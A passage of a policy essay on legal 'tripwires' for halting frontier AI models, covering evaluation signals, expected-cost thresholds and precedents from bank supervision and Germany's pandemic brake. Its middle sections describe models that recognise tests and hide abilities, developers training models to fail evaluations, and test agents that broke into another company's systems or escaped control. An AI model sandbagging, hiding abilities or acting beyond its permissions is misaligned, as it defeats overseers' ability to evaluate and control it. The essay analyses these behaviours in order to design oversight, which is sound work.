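A public tripwire could copy the August rule and require a response unless tests rule a danger out. Such a rule suits a fast-moving field, but it can justify almost any response, because no test can prove that a model is harmless. The rule would have to name the tests and the result that would rule the danger out. The response should also be limited at first, as OpenAI's was.

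AI-research ability is harder to test than cyber skill, because the danger lies in how much models speed up the work of a whole company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated this inside Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If a tripwire had required action at a doubling, nobody could have told whether Anthropic had crossed it.

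The public cannot check the finding either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The evaluators could still publish their broad conclusions and describe what was missing. An order based on such evidence would need a judge who could read the full version in private.

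### Time horizons and the speed of growth

METR also publishes the best-known general measure of progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's original plot, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

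A judge can easily understand what a 12-hour task is, and an independent group measures the time horizon. But the measurement covers mostly software work with checkable answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. A long horizon therefore indicates general ability but is weak evidence of any particular danger.

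The estimates can also be too imprecise to support an order. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the threshold had been 24 hours, both sides in a legal dispute could have cited that estimate as support. The interval was so wide because the test had few tasks left that were too hard for the model. Newsroom America reports that METR added far longer tasks in November, which helps until models can do most of those as well.

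If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold in a year, and an oversight body that takes about three months to decide will be judging a model that is no longer the most capable. This is a reason to watch the speed of growth as well as the level. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders learned of this only in November, when OpenAI chose to publish.

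Other measures also show acceleration, but at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024 on Epoch's own capability index and to October 2024 on METR's time horizons. A tripwire based on speed would have gone off in different years depending on which measure its drafters picked. Some of the apparent acceleration may also be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that OpenAI's is, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects so and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

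Fast improvement is a good reason to test more often and to set other thresholds further below the point of danger, but not to halt a particular model, since the model may still end up at a harmless level.

### Incidents and forecasts of harm

An incident is the easiest signal to explain, because something has already gone wrong. Unlike a test, it also covers dangers that nobody listed beforehand. But waiting for an incident delays intervention. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and that once it exists, it may be impossible to prove to other countries that every copy is gone.

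Others may notice an incident before the developer does. Perez recounts that OpenAI agents under test reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and that Hugging Face caught and blocked them four days before OpenAI realized the agents were its own. A tripwire that counts only developers' own reports would have been delayed by those four days. The oversight body should accept reports from anyone and be able to act before it knows whose model is responsible, for instance by asking every developer to check its running agents.

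Other incidents stay inside the company. The Rupture Brief reports that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing. If any report of such an incident could trigger a halt, developers would have a strong reason not to write one. It makes more sense to base the threshold on an incident's severity and to punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

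A report doesn't guarantee a response, either. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop had been possible, people lacked either the legal authority or the technical means.

Forecast harm is what all the other signals are trying to approximate. In principle, as Karnofsky puts it, precautions are worth taking when they reduce the expected damage by more than they cost:

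E[damage without precautions] − E[damage with precautions] > cost of precautions,

where the cost includes the benefits people lose while a model is delayed or restricted. A bill can state how many deaths or dollars count as a catastrophe, but somebody still has to estimate the probability. People also respond to new dangers. If AI made fraud easier, banks might improve their detection before the losses became very large.

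Recent forecasts do not inspire confidence. On 14 January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software work were much too low. Forecasting harm is even harder, because it requires predicting both when an ability will arrive and what people will do with it. Forecasts belong in the drafting of a tripwire, when critics have months to challenge them, rather than in the decision to issue an order, when each side would bring its own expert.

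### How developers and models can defeat a signal

A developer wants a low score on a test that can set off a tripwire. It could train a model to fail the questions it expects while leaving the underlying skill intact, or submit a weaker version than the one it uses itself. Fairness requires the oversight body to publish the ability it tests for and the threshold, but it can keep the individual questions secret and change them often. It should also choose which version to test.

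Models may behave differently during a test. Pachocki expects models to become increasingly aware that they are being evaluated or trained, and expects the main current methods of auditing their behaviour to get worse. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or act more carefully than usual. A low score would then be weak evidence of safety. A successful attack on a test network would still prove that the model has the skill, but not that it would beat an alert security team. Testers should therefore compare results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and the developer usually holds those records.

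The trading evidence showed that people may hurry when they see a threshold coming. Barnett expects something similar from governments, which might stockpile chips if they foresee a worldwide ban on advanced training. A developer would gain little by rushing a large run to beat a limit if the rule also covered the use and release of models trained earlier. Requiring notice of large runs months ahead would also help, because the oversight body would see the rush as it happened.

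### Combining signals

The signals have different weaknesses, so an oversight body can use each for the decision it suits:

1. A developer that plans a training run above a set amount of compute notifies the oversight body and gives it access for testing.
2. Testers run cheap tests of dangerous abilities during and after training. If the model clearly fails them, work continues.
3. If the cheap tests cannot rule out a danger, limited restrictions apply while testers run the hardest practical test.
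4. If the model passes that test, or causes a serious incident at any stage, the oversight body may issue a halt order.

The third step follows OpenAI's response in August, except that someone else runs the tests. Growth in time horizons or a sudden drop in loss can determine how often the tests take place. The test results can also keep the first step up to date. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the compute threshold whenever a model needs less compute than earlier models did to reach a given score on a broad set of tests.

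A drafter must also decide whether one signal is enough for a halt or whether two must agree. Requiring two reduces false alarms but increases misses, and it achieves little if both signals measure the same thing. In Ivanov's data, perplexity and release date together explained 90 percent of the variation in capability scores, so a high capability score would add little evidence to a low perplexity. A test result and another company's report of an intrusion corroborate each other much better, because they come from different people and fail for different reasons. The rule should not require a second signal for a serious incident, because if a model has already broken into someone's systems, a good test score is more likely to reflect a fault in the test than a safe model.

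## Setting the threshold: false alarms, misses and their costs

Any test will sometimes flag a safe model or pass a dangerous one. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also halts more safe ones. The right threshold depends on how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous, and on how the harm a halt would cause compares with the harm it would prevent.

### The basic rule

The decision depends on four quantities:

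- p is the chance that the model is really dangerous, given the signal.
- L is the loss if a dangerous model carries on.
- r is the share of that loss that a halt would avert, from 0 to 1.
- C is the cost of the halt, which people pay whether or not the model is dangerous.

Without a halt, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × L × (1 − r) + C. Halting is therefore the better choice when

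p × L × r > C,

and the lowest probability that justifies a halt is

p* = C / (L × r).

This is Karnofsky's condition for worthwhile precautions, split into parts that people can argue about separately. The easiest part to forget is r. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If so, halting Fable 5 averted little of the danger, however serious the danger was.

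Doctors have reasoned this way since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula with the same form as p*, in which C is the harm from treatment, L is the harm from the untreated disease and r is the share of that harm the treatment prevents. The threshold can be very low or very high. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

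Djulbegovic and colleagues also multiply the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds it compared with the disease. A doctor can ask the patient about this, but an oversight body acts for millions of people who would give different answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some people will tolerate more false alarms and others more misses. Choosing the weight is a political decision, so a legislature has more right to make it than the staff who run the tests.

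### What a positive test means

Suppose that 1 percent of the models an oversight body tests are dangerous, and that the test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. The consequences are easiest to see with 10,000 models, though no oversight body will ever test that many.

| Group | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that a model in the group is dangerous |
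|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Positive on one test | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Positive on two independent tests | 81 | about 25 | 77% |

A model that fails a 90 percent accurate test is still probably safe, because there are so many more safe models to flag by mistake. In general, if b is the base rate (the share of models that are dangerous), s the share of dangerous models the test catches and f the share of safe models it flags, then

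p = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

Requiring a second independent test to confirm the first raises the chance that a flagged model is dangerous to 77 percent, but only 81 percent of dangerous models fail both tests and are caught.

If L = 100, r = 0.5 and C = 1, a halt is worthwhile when p is above 1 / (100 × 0.5), or 2 percent. An untested model is below that threshold, and a model with one positive result is far above it. Halting the flagged model averts an expected loss of 7.7 at a cost of 1.

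The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If each test has a 5 percent false alarm rate and the oversight body tests twenty safe models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The chance is the same if it runs twenty independent tests on one safe model, so every danger a legislature adds to the list makes a needless halt more likely.

A drafter who is considering a looser pass mark should apply the 2 percent line to the additional models it would flag, rather than to all flagged models. Suppose the looser mark would catch 98 percent of dangerous models but flag 20 percent of safe ones. It would add 8 dangerous models and 1,485 safe ones to the flagged group, so only about 0.5 percent of the additional halts would stop a real danger. That is below 2 percent, so the pass mark should stay where it is, even though a flagged model would have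 a 4.7 percent chance of being dangerous under the looser mark.

### Why most justified halts will prove unnecessary

In this example, an oversight body is right to halt a model after one positive test, even though the model will turn out to be safe about 85 times in 100. If the body halts models when p is just above 2 percent, about 49 in 50 of those halts will be unnecessary. The less harm a halt does compared with the loss it is meant to prevent, the more often a sensible body will halt a harmless model.

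It is therefore unfair to judge an order by how it turned out. A reviewer should ask whether the result and the published rule justified it on the day. The Canadian government wants its Supreme Court to judge the 2022 emergency in the same way. The outcome may not even be visible, because a dangerous model that the body stops in time does no harm. From outside, the halt looks just like a false alarm unless someone investigates the model thoroughly while it is stopped.

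A careless or hostile oversight body could exploit this argument by describing every needless halt as a reasonable precaution. Only a long record can show whether that description is true. If the test were as good as in the example, the chance that 30 halts in a row were all false alarms would be less than 1 percent. For five in a row, the chance would be 43 percent, and halts of frontier models will be rare. The body should state in advance what share of its alarms it expects to be false, partly because unexplained false alarms erode public trust. It should also publish how every positive result turned out, including those that led only to a brief hold, because that record will grow faster than a record of halts alone.

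### A short hold, then a longer halt

A halt that lasts for months costs more than a brief one. If the long halt costs 10 and everything else in the example stays the same, the threshold rises to 20 percent. One positive test no longer justifies the long halt, but two do. The oversight body can run the second test during a short hold, which costs 1 and keeps the model from doing harm in the meantime.

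| Policy, per 10,000 models | Loss averted | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt after one positive | 4,500 | 5,850 | −1,350 |
| Short hold after one positive, long halt after two | 4,050 | about 1,640 | about 2,410 |

The two-tier policy lets through nine dangerous models that the first test caught, but it avoids a long halt for about 470 safe models.

*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a similar medical model from 1980, with two thresholds. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor does nothing. Between the two, the doctor orders more tests, and above the upper one, the doctor starts treatment without further tests. A tripwire also needs an upper threshold. If L were 1,000 instead of 100, an immediate long halt would do slightly better than waiting for confirmation. Missing nine dangerous models would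 add 4,500 in losses, while confirmation would prevent only about 4,200, after subtracting the losses from the short holds.

The hold must also prevent more expected harm than it causes. At a 15 percent chance of danger, it does so if more than about 6.5 percent of the loss would otherwise occur during the second test. A model in public use might easily meet that condition, while one that only a few testers can access might not.

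Some proposals hold every new model without waiting for a signal of danger. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers should use a new model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after they register it with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. A uniform wait treats competitors alike and needs no finding of danger, but it also delays every safe model. In the example, a hold that costs 1 would be worthwhile only if more than 2 percent of the models it covered were dangerous. The proposal helps meet this condition by covering only models substantially more capable than those that have already completed the wait.

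### Why similar tests add less

The jump from 15 to 77 percent depends on the two tests' errors being unrelated. If half of the safe models that fail the first test also fail the second, perhaps because both tests count skill at repairing software as skill at attacking it, about 248 safe models fail both, and the chance that a model failing both is dangerous is only 25 percent. If the tests always make the same errors, the second adds no information and the chance stays at 15 percent.

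Correlation between the tests also affects misses. If the oversight body acted when either of two independent tests was positive, it would catch 99 percent of dangerous models. But a model that hides an ability from one test will probably hide it from a similar one, so the real figure could be close to 90 percent. Designers of the confirming test should therefore estimate how often both tests fail together instead of multiplying their error rates.

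### A threshold from real test results

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks. It proposes a series of thresholds that runs from helping with multi-step operations, to finding software flaws independently, to breaking into well-defended targets without human help. A model crosses the lowest threshold, and needs stronger safeguards, if it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model had done this before 2026, but two models released that April did. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in an earlier evaluation and 6 of 10 in a more recent one.

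Two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the threshold to apply only when the lower end of this range is above zero, so that one lucky success cannot trigger it. But with the statistical method they chose, a single success in ten already puts the lower end above zero. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would cross the threshold in 40 percent of ten-attempt tests and 92 percent of fifty-attempt tests. Anterola and colleagues are right to insist that testers fix the number of attempts and the computing budget beforehand, because otherwise either side could change the result by changing the test.

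A stricter rule might require the lower end to be above 5 percent, which takes three successes in ten. It would miss a model with a true success rate of 20 percent about two times in three. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because any other number would need justification. Zero seems reasonable for a threshold that triggers only extra safeguards, since a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps by accident. A long halt should require stronger evidence, because success in a simulation does not establish how often the model would succeed against real companies.

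### The inputs nobody knows

The largest unknown is the base rate, the share of frontier models that are dangerous. That share will change as models improve, so the same test result will imply a different probability of danger at different times.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Chance of danger after one positive | After two independent positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
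| 10% | 67% | 97% |

An oversight body can often decide without settling the base rate. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends breakeven analysis when regulators know only a range of possible values. The regulators work out what value would change the decision, then ask whether the true value could plausibly be on the other side of it. In the example, one positive test justifies a halt that costs 1 if more than about 1 model in 880 is dangerous. People who put the share at 1 percent and people who put it at 10 percent can therefore support the same order.

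The loss is hard to estimate too. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public release gives them. They chose many of the inputs themselves and call the figure illustrative. They find that a public release would add more than $1 billion a year in harm at any cybercrime cost in their range, though this depends on their other assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

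Drafters can also count the same uncertainty twice, a mistake that Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of being misused, and misuse would cause a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from a dangerous model is then 100, the value of L in the example. If a drafter also multiplies p by 10 percent, the benefit of a halt after one positive test falls from 7.7 to 0.77, which is less than the cost of 1, so the mistake reverses the decision.

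*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) argues that regulators should use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds but should not rely on them alone, because the inputs are so uncertain. It also warns that a strict limit on estimated risk would encourage people to produce low estimates. This is another reason to use such estimates only when drafting the rule and to base the rule itself on a test result. Even in medicine, there is no agreed method for finding the treatment threshold, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*.

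### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, explains how irreversible decisions like this differ from ordinary ones. A government that keeps an ancient forest can still clear it next year, but it can't restore the forest after clearing it. Clearing now is therefore justified only if it is better than both keeping the forest forever and waiting to learn more before choosing. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from waiting.

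The short hold in the example has this kind of value. If the oversight body had to choose between a long halt and no action after one positive test, it should do nothing, because the halt costs 10 and averts only 7.7. A hold followed by a second test is worth about 4.1 per flagged model, after all costs. Nearly all of this gain comes from the new information. The OECD points out that delay achieves nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved, so a hold should begin only when someone has a test ready to run.

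Halts can do irreversible harm too. A developer's customers may leave for good, and a patient may die while a model that could have helped is offline. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, accept that irreversibility favours caution but conclude that other economic effects leave this argument with a weak basis. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) is more favourable to early action, arguing that in some complex systems the losses from delay multiply while those from acting early only add up, as happened with pandemic responses. That is plausible for a model that spreads or helps to build its successor, but less so for one that gives a few people bad advice.

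Acting early also leaves a margin in case the halt works poorly. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff. Even a driver who knows where the edge is should brake well before it, because the car may take longer to stop than expected. The threshold should allow for how much a model could improve between the test and when the halt takes effect.

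### Precaution against cost-benefit analysis

The rule p × L × r > C is a form of cost-benefit analysis. The main alternative is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration states the weak version, that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The decision rule is consistent with this version, since it can justify a halt at a 2 percent chance of danger. The strong version, in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

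*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), the best-known attack on the strong version of the principle, argues that it forbids every option, because inaction and regulation both carry risks. The June 2026 order, for example, took Mythos 5 away from attackers, but also from the partners who were using it for defence. Either the halt or leaving the model online could be called precautionary, depending on which of these effects one considers alone.

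In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) replies that strong precaution need not cause paralysis. It creates a presumption in favour of regulation that a company can overcome with evidence, as in American drug approval. The law can also let a company overcome the presumption by proving that its product's benefits outweigh the costs. Sachs contrasts this with the US chemicals law of 1976, which made the government prove that a substance posed an unreasonable risk and left most chemicals without basic safety data. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, Mandel and Gathii (2006) find merit in Sunstein's criticism but think his proposals leave the problems of cost-benefit analysis unsolved.

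Sachs's argument works best where companies know how to produce evidence of safety, as drug makers do with clinical trials. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe. If so, a general duty to prove safety would either stop every such model or, as Westover expects, lead auditors under commercial pressure to approve weak arguments.

Phillips-Robins and Sunstein disagree about what to do when nobody can put a number on p. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) denies that this is a real obstacle, arguing that officials have to choose and any choice implies some view of the odds, so they should state that view openly and give reasons alongside the numbers. Sunstein answers that a choice is not evidence about the world. His two Labradors also make decisions about cars and strangers, and nobody would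 treat the probabilities implied by those decisions as knowledge. Both points can be right. An oversight body has to rely on some estimate, but it should publish a range and the basis for it, since a single figure would suggest that the body knows more than it does.

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) recommends the maximin rule for AI, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Critics object that a state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate many existing laws. A published test partly meets the critics' concern, because the developer can dispute a measured result instead of someone's belief about the future.

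By 2024 Sunstein accepted that maximin can be sensible when the probabilities are unknown, the worst case is very bad and avoiding it means giving up little. He builds on the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who adds that the threat must be realistic. But Sunstein notes that eliminating every worst case from AI would also give up extraordinary benefits. This objection is strong against an indefinite ban but weak against a two-week hold on a model that has just failed a test. The two approaches therefore mostly agree about temporary measures that sacrifice little, and disagree when a measure would sacrifice a lot.

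The burden of proof can follow the same division. After one positive test, a developer that wants to avoid a short hold should have to show that the result was wrong. This is much easier than proving the model safe in general, so it avoids most of Westover's difficulty. An oversight body that wants to extend the hold into a long halt should have to prove its case with a second test that could have come out the other way.

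## How much of the response should be automatic

Once a model crosses a threshold, the law can stop it immediately or let an official decide whether to stop it. Two other designs fall between these options.

| Design | Speed | Neutrality | Fit to the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic: the measure applies as soon as the signal reaches the threshold | Immediate | High, since nobody chooses whom to stop | Poor if the case is unusual |
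| Automatic unless overridden: an official can lift or replace the measure by giving reasons | Immediate | Fairly high, though exceptions can hide favours | Better, if the official knows the facts |
| Duty to decide: an official must act, or explain why not, by a deadline | As fast as the deadline | Moderate, since the official has a choice but cannot ignore the case | Good |
| Free discretion: an official may act or do nothing | From minutes to never | Low | Best, if the official is well informed and impartial |

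Stock exchange halts are fully automatic, while the June 2026 order was discretionary. US bank supervisors have used the two middle designs for more than thirty years.

### Prompt corrective action

After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed bank regulators for acting too late. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which ties what supervisors must do to how much capital a bank has left. Capital is essentially the owners' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures them.

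The duties in this table come from the U.S. Code. The ratios are those in force when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system in *Bank Regulation* (2011).

| Band | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No payout to owners that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
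| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one severe measure, such as a forced share sale, a merger or the dismissal of directors; no executive bonuses without approval |
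| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | A receiver within 90 days, unless the supervisor justifies another course |

One bad ratio is enough to move a bank down a band. Supervisors can also apply some of the next band's restrictions when the ratios don't require them, if the bank's condition or practices are unsafe and it has had notice and a chance to be heard.

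In the lowest band, the supervisor normally has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the failed bank. It can do something else only if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the supervisor makes a new one. If the bank's average capital is still that low in the quarter beginning 270 days after it entered the band, the supervisor must appoint a receiver. The only exception is a bank that meets several financial tests and that the heads of both agencies certify as viable. The supervisor must therefore justify waiting repeatedly, and this becomes harder over time.

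If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the supervisor's inspector general, an internal watchdog, must investigate. Within six months of the loss becoming apparent, the inspector general must report why it happened and how well the agency supervised the bank. The review is required even if the bank never fell below a capital threshold, so it also covers failures that the thresholds didn't catch.

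### What the rule achieved

The early record looked good. GAO counted 1,235 banks in the three lowest bands in 1992 and only 14 in 2005, though it attributed the decline partly to a strong economy.

The financial crisis was a much harder test. From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into those bands. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 were still open and out of trouble at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without entering the process. GAO found that losses were about a third of a failed bank's assets whether or not it had gone through prompt corrective action. The article *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that studies of the crisis found a higher average loss rate than before the rule existed.

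These figures do not show what would have happened without the rule. The comparison of losses covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any bank that raised capital early to avoid the lower bands. Regulators told GAO that the rule encouraged banks to do this. A severe crisis would also have increased losses under any system.

The evidence on timing is more damaging. Capital often falls only after loans have gone bad, and nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Regulators had the discretion to act sooner. More than 80 percent of these banks had been on a regulatory watch list, on average for more than a year. In many cases, regulators still took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before the bank failed or the capital rule applied.

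Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without triggering the rule. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the bank's parent company had a capital ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size. But the bank had invested in long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. Many of its deposits also exceeded the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $20 billion.

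The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, knew about many of these weaknesses. The bank had three times as many open supervisory concerns as the average for its group. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not completed it when the bank closed eight months later. Officials told GAO that more specific criteria for enforcement could limit examiners' ability to deal with new risks, but the bank's examiners had that freedom and still acted too late.

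GAO wants Congress to add triggers for other dangers, such as interest-rate risk and poor management. FDIC officials agreed that this would help but warned that the factors behind past crises may not matter in the next one, which is also Schmitt's objection. GAO reports that Congress had not acted by February 2026.

### Germany's pandemic brake

Germany went further and let a statute impose restrictions without any official's decision. During the pandemic, the chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed on common measures, but the states applied them inconsistently. In April 2021 the federal parliament therefore put restrictions directly into law, in a scheme known as the federal emergency brake.

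The brake applied in any city or district where the seven-day rate of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. Two days later, a curfew began from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and people could meet privately with only one person from outside their household. Both rules had exceptions. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that schools had to close at a rate above 165. The restrictions ended two days after the rate had been below 100 for five working days in a row, and the law expired on 30 June.

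About 280 constitutional complaints soon followed, according to The Local. Twelve days after the brake took effect, the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend the curfew while it considered the case (*Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews imposed by federal law*, 2021). It upheld the curfew and contact restrictions that November, almost five months after they had expired.

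One objection was that automatic law narrows access to the courts. Usually an authority hears the person affected, makes a decision and defends it before a judge. A statute that takes effect by itself removes the decision that this person would have challenged. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) accepts that legislation generally reduces judicial review of individual cases, and that people have much less chance to be heard beforehand. The Court nevertheless upheld the design:

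- The constitutional right to go to court against public authority covers acts of the executive. The Constitutional Court itself reviews acts of parliament.
- People could still ask an ordinary court to declare that a restriction did not apply to them.
- The realistic alternative was a general regulation issued by the executive, which would have given individuals hardly more protection.
- The states' uneven record gave parliament a good reason to take over a task that usually belongs to officials, who still interpreted and enforced the rules.

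The Court also accepted the threshold. The infection rate gave the earliest warning, and a public institute published it daily in a form anyone could understand. The judges asked only whether parliament's choice of 100 was tenable given what it knew at the time. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, objected that this standard is especially weak in a pandemic, when many measures can seem justifiable.

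The Court's summary, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021), emphasises that the restrictions were local and could last about two months at most. The full ruling adds that the longer a measure based on an uncertain forecast stays in force, the less a legislature can rely on that forecast if it could get better evidence. A tripwire for AI would need the same limit because its thresholds would also rest on early and uncertain evidence.

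But much of the Court's reasoning depended on the brake applying to almost everyone in Germany. It noted that a law directed at particular persons needs a compelling justification. A rule on frontier models could be worded generally and still affect only a handful of companies. An oversight body could easily deal with each company individually, so it could not argue that individual decisions were impractical. Even if a hold begins automatically, the body should issue a written notice naming the developer, the test result and the rule, so that the developer has a decision to challenge.

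### Letting staff stop the work

A fixed threshold cannot respond to a danger that nobody thought to measure, but an engineer might notice one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run there if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk:

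1. The staff member asks a designated colleague to stop the run. That colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, so that it cannot manipulate them.
2. The staff member sends a justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within the hour.
3. If the threat seems credible, the project's board and a senior government official hear of it within several more hours.
4. Increasingly senior people must approve a longer pause, and the board has the final say.

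Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power. Anyone on the production line can pull a cord that stops the line while someone deals with a suspected fault.

A staff member who can pause the project could use that power to sabotage it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but worries that a model might escape control within hours or even minutes, while acknowledging that this is speculative. Requiring senior approval after an hour limits the damage a saboteur could do.

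Giving staff the power to order a pause of an hour or so suits training better than public use. Pausing training for an hour wastes some computing time, while an hour without a widely used model could disrupt a hospital. Staff at a private company may also own its shares or fear for their jobs, so they might rarely use the power. Still, it is sensible to add such a pause to a public tripwire because it gives the oversight body time to look at a danger its tests do not cover.

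### A short hold by default

The best default for frontier AI is a short automatic hold, with a human decision for anything longer. The automatic measure should be no more severe than the signal alone can justify. In the earlier example, one positive test justified only a brief hold. A longer halt required a second test and someone to judge what the two results meant together.

A statute could set out the procedure as follows:

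1. An independent tester certifies that a model has reached a published threshold, or the oversight body confirms a serious incident. A hold begins immediately and lasts, for example, 14 days.
2. The oversight body can lift the hold early if it gives written reasons and a second agency agrees.
3. Before the 14 days are over, the body must either order a longer halt or release the model, and give its reasons.
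4. If it fails to decide, the hold ends.

The last step reverses the banking rule, under which a bank in the lowest band goes into receivership unless officials justify something else. The default differs because a model with one positive test is probably safe, unlike a bank with almost no capital, which is probably close to failure. The drawback is that a slow oversight body could let a dangerous model proceed. The law should therefore require the decision in step 3.

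Only the legal consequence is automatic here. A tester still has to judge whether the model passed, and does so under the kind of pressure Karnofsky described, so the tester should not depend on officials or developers for money or promotion.

Under this procedure, Amazon's report on Fable 5 would not have been enough to stop the model. Independent testers would first have had to reproduce the bypass and compare it with a published severity standard. If the bypass had met the standard, Anthropic and its customers would have known the hold's end date on the first evening. If it had not, officials who still considered the model dangerous would have had to use a separate discretionary power and defend that choice.

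### Hiding behind the rule or overriding it

Officials may treat a threshold as permission to do nothing until a model reaches it, a risk that has precedent in banking. After the financial crisis, the FDIC's inspector general found that examiners had been reluctant to act against banks that still counted as well capitalised, even after identifying the weaknesses that later ruined those banks.

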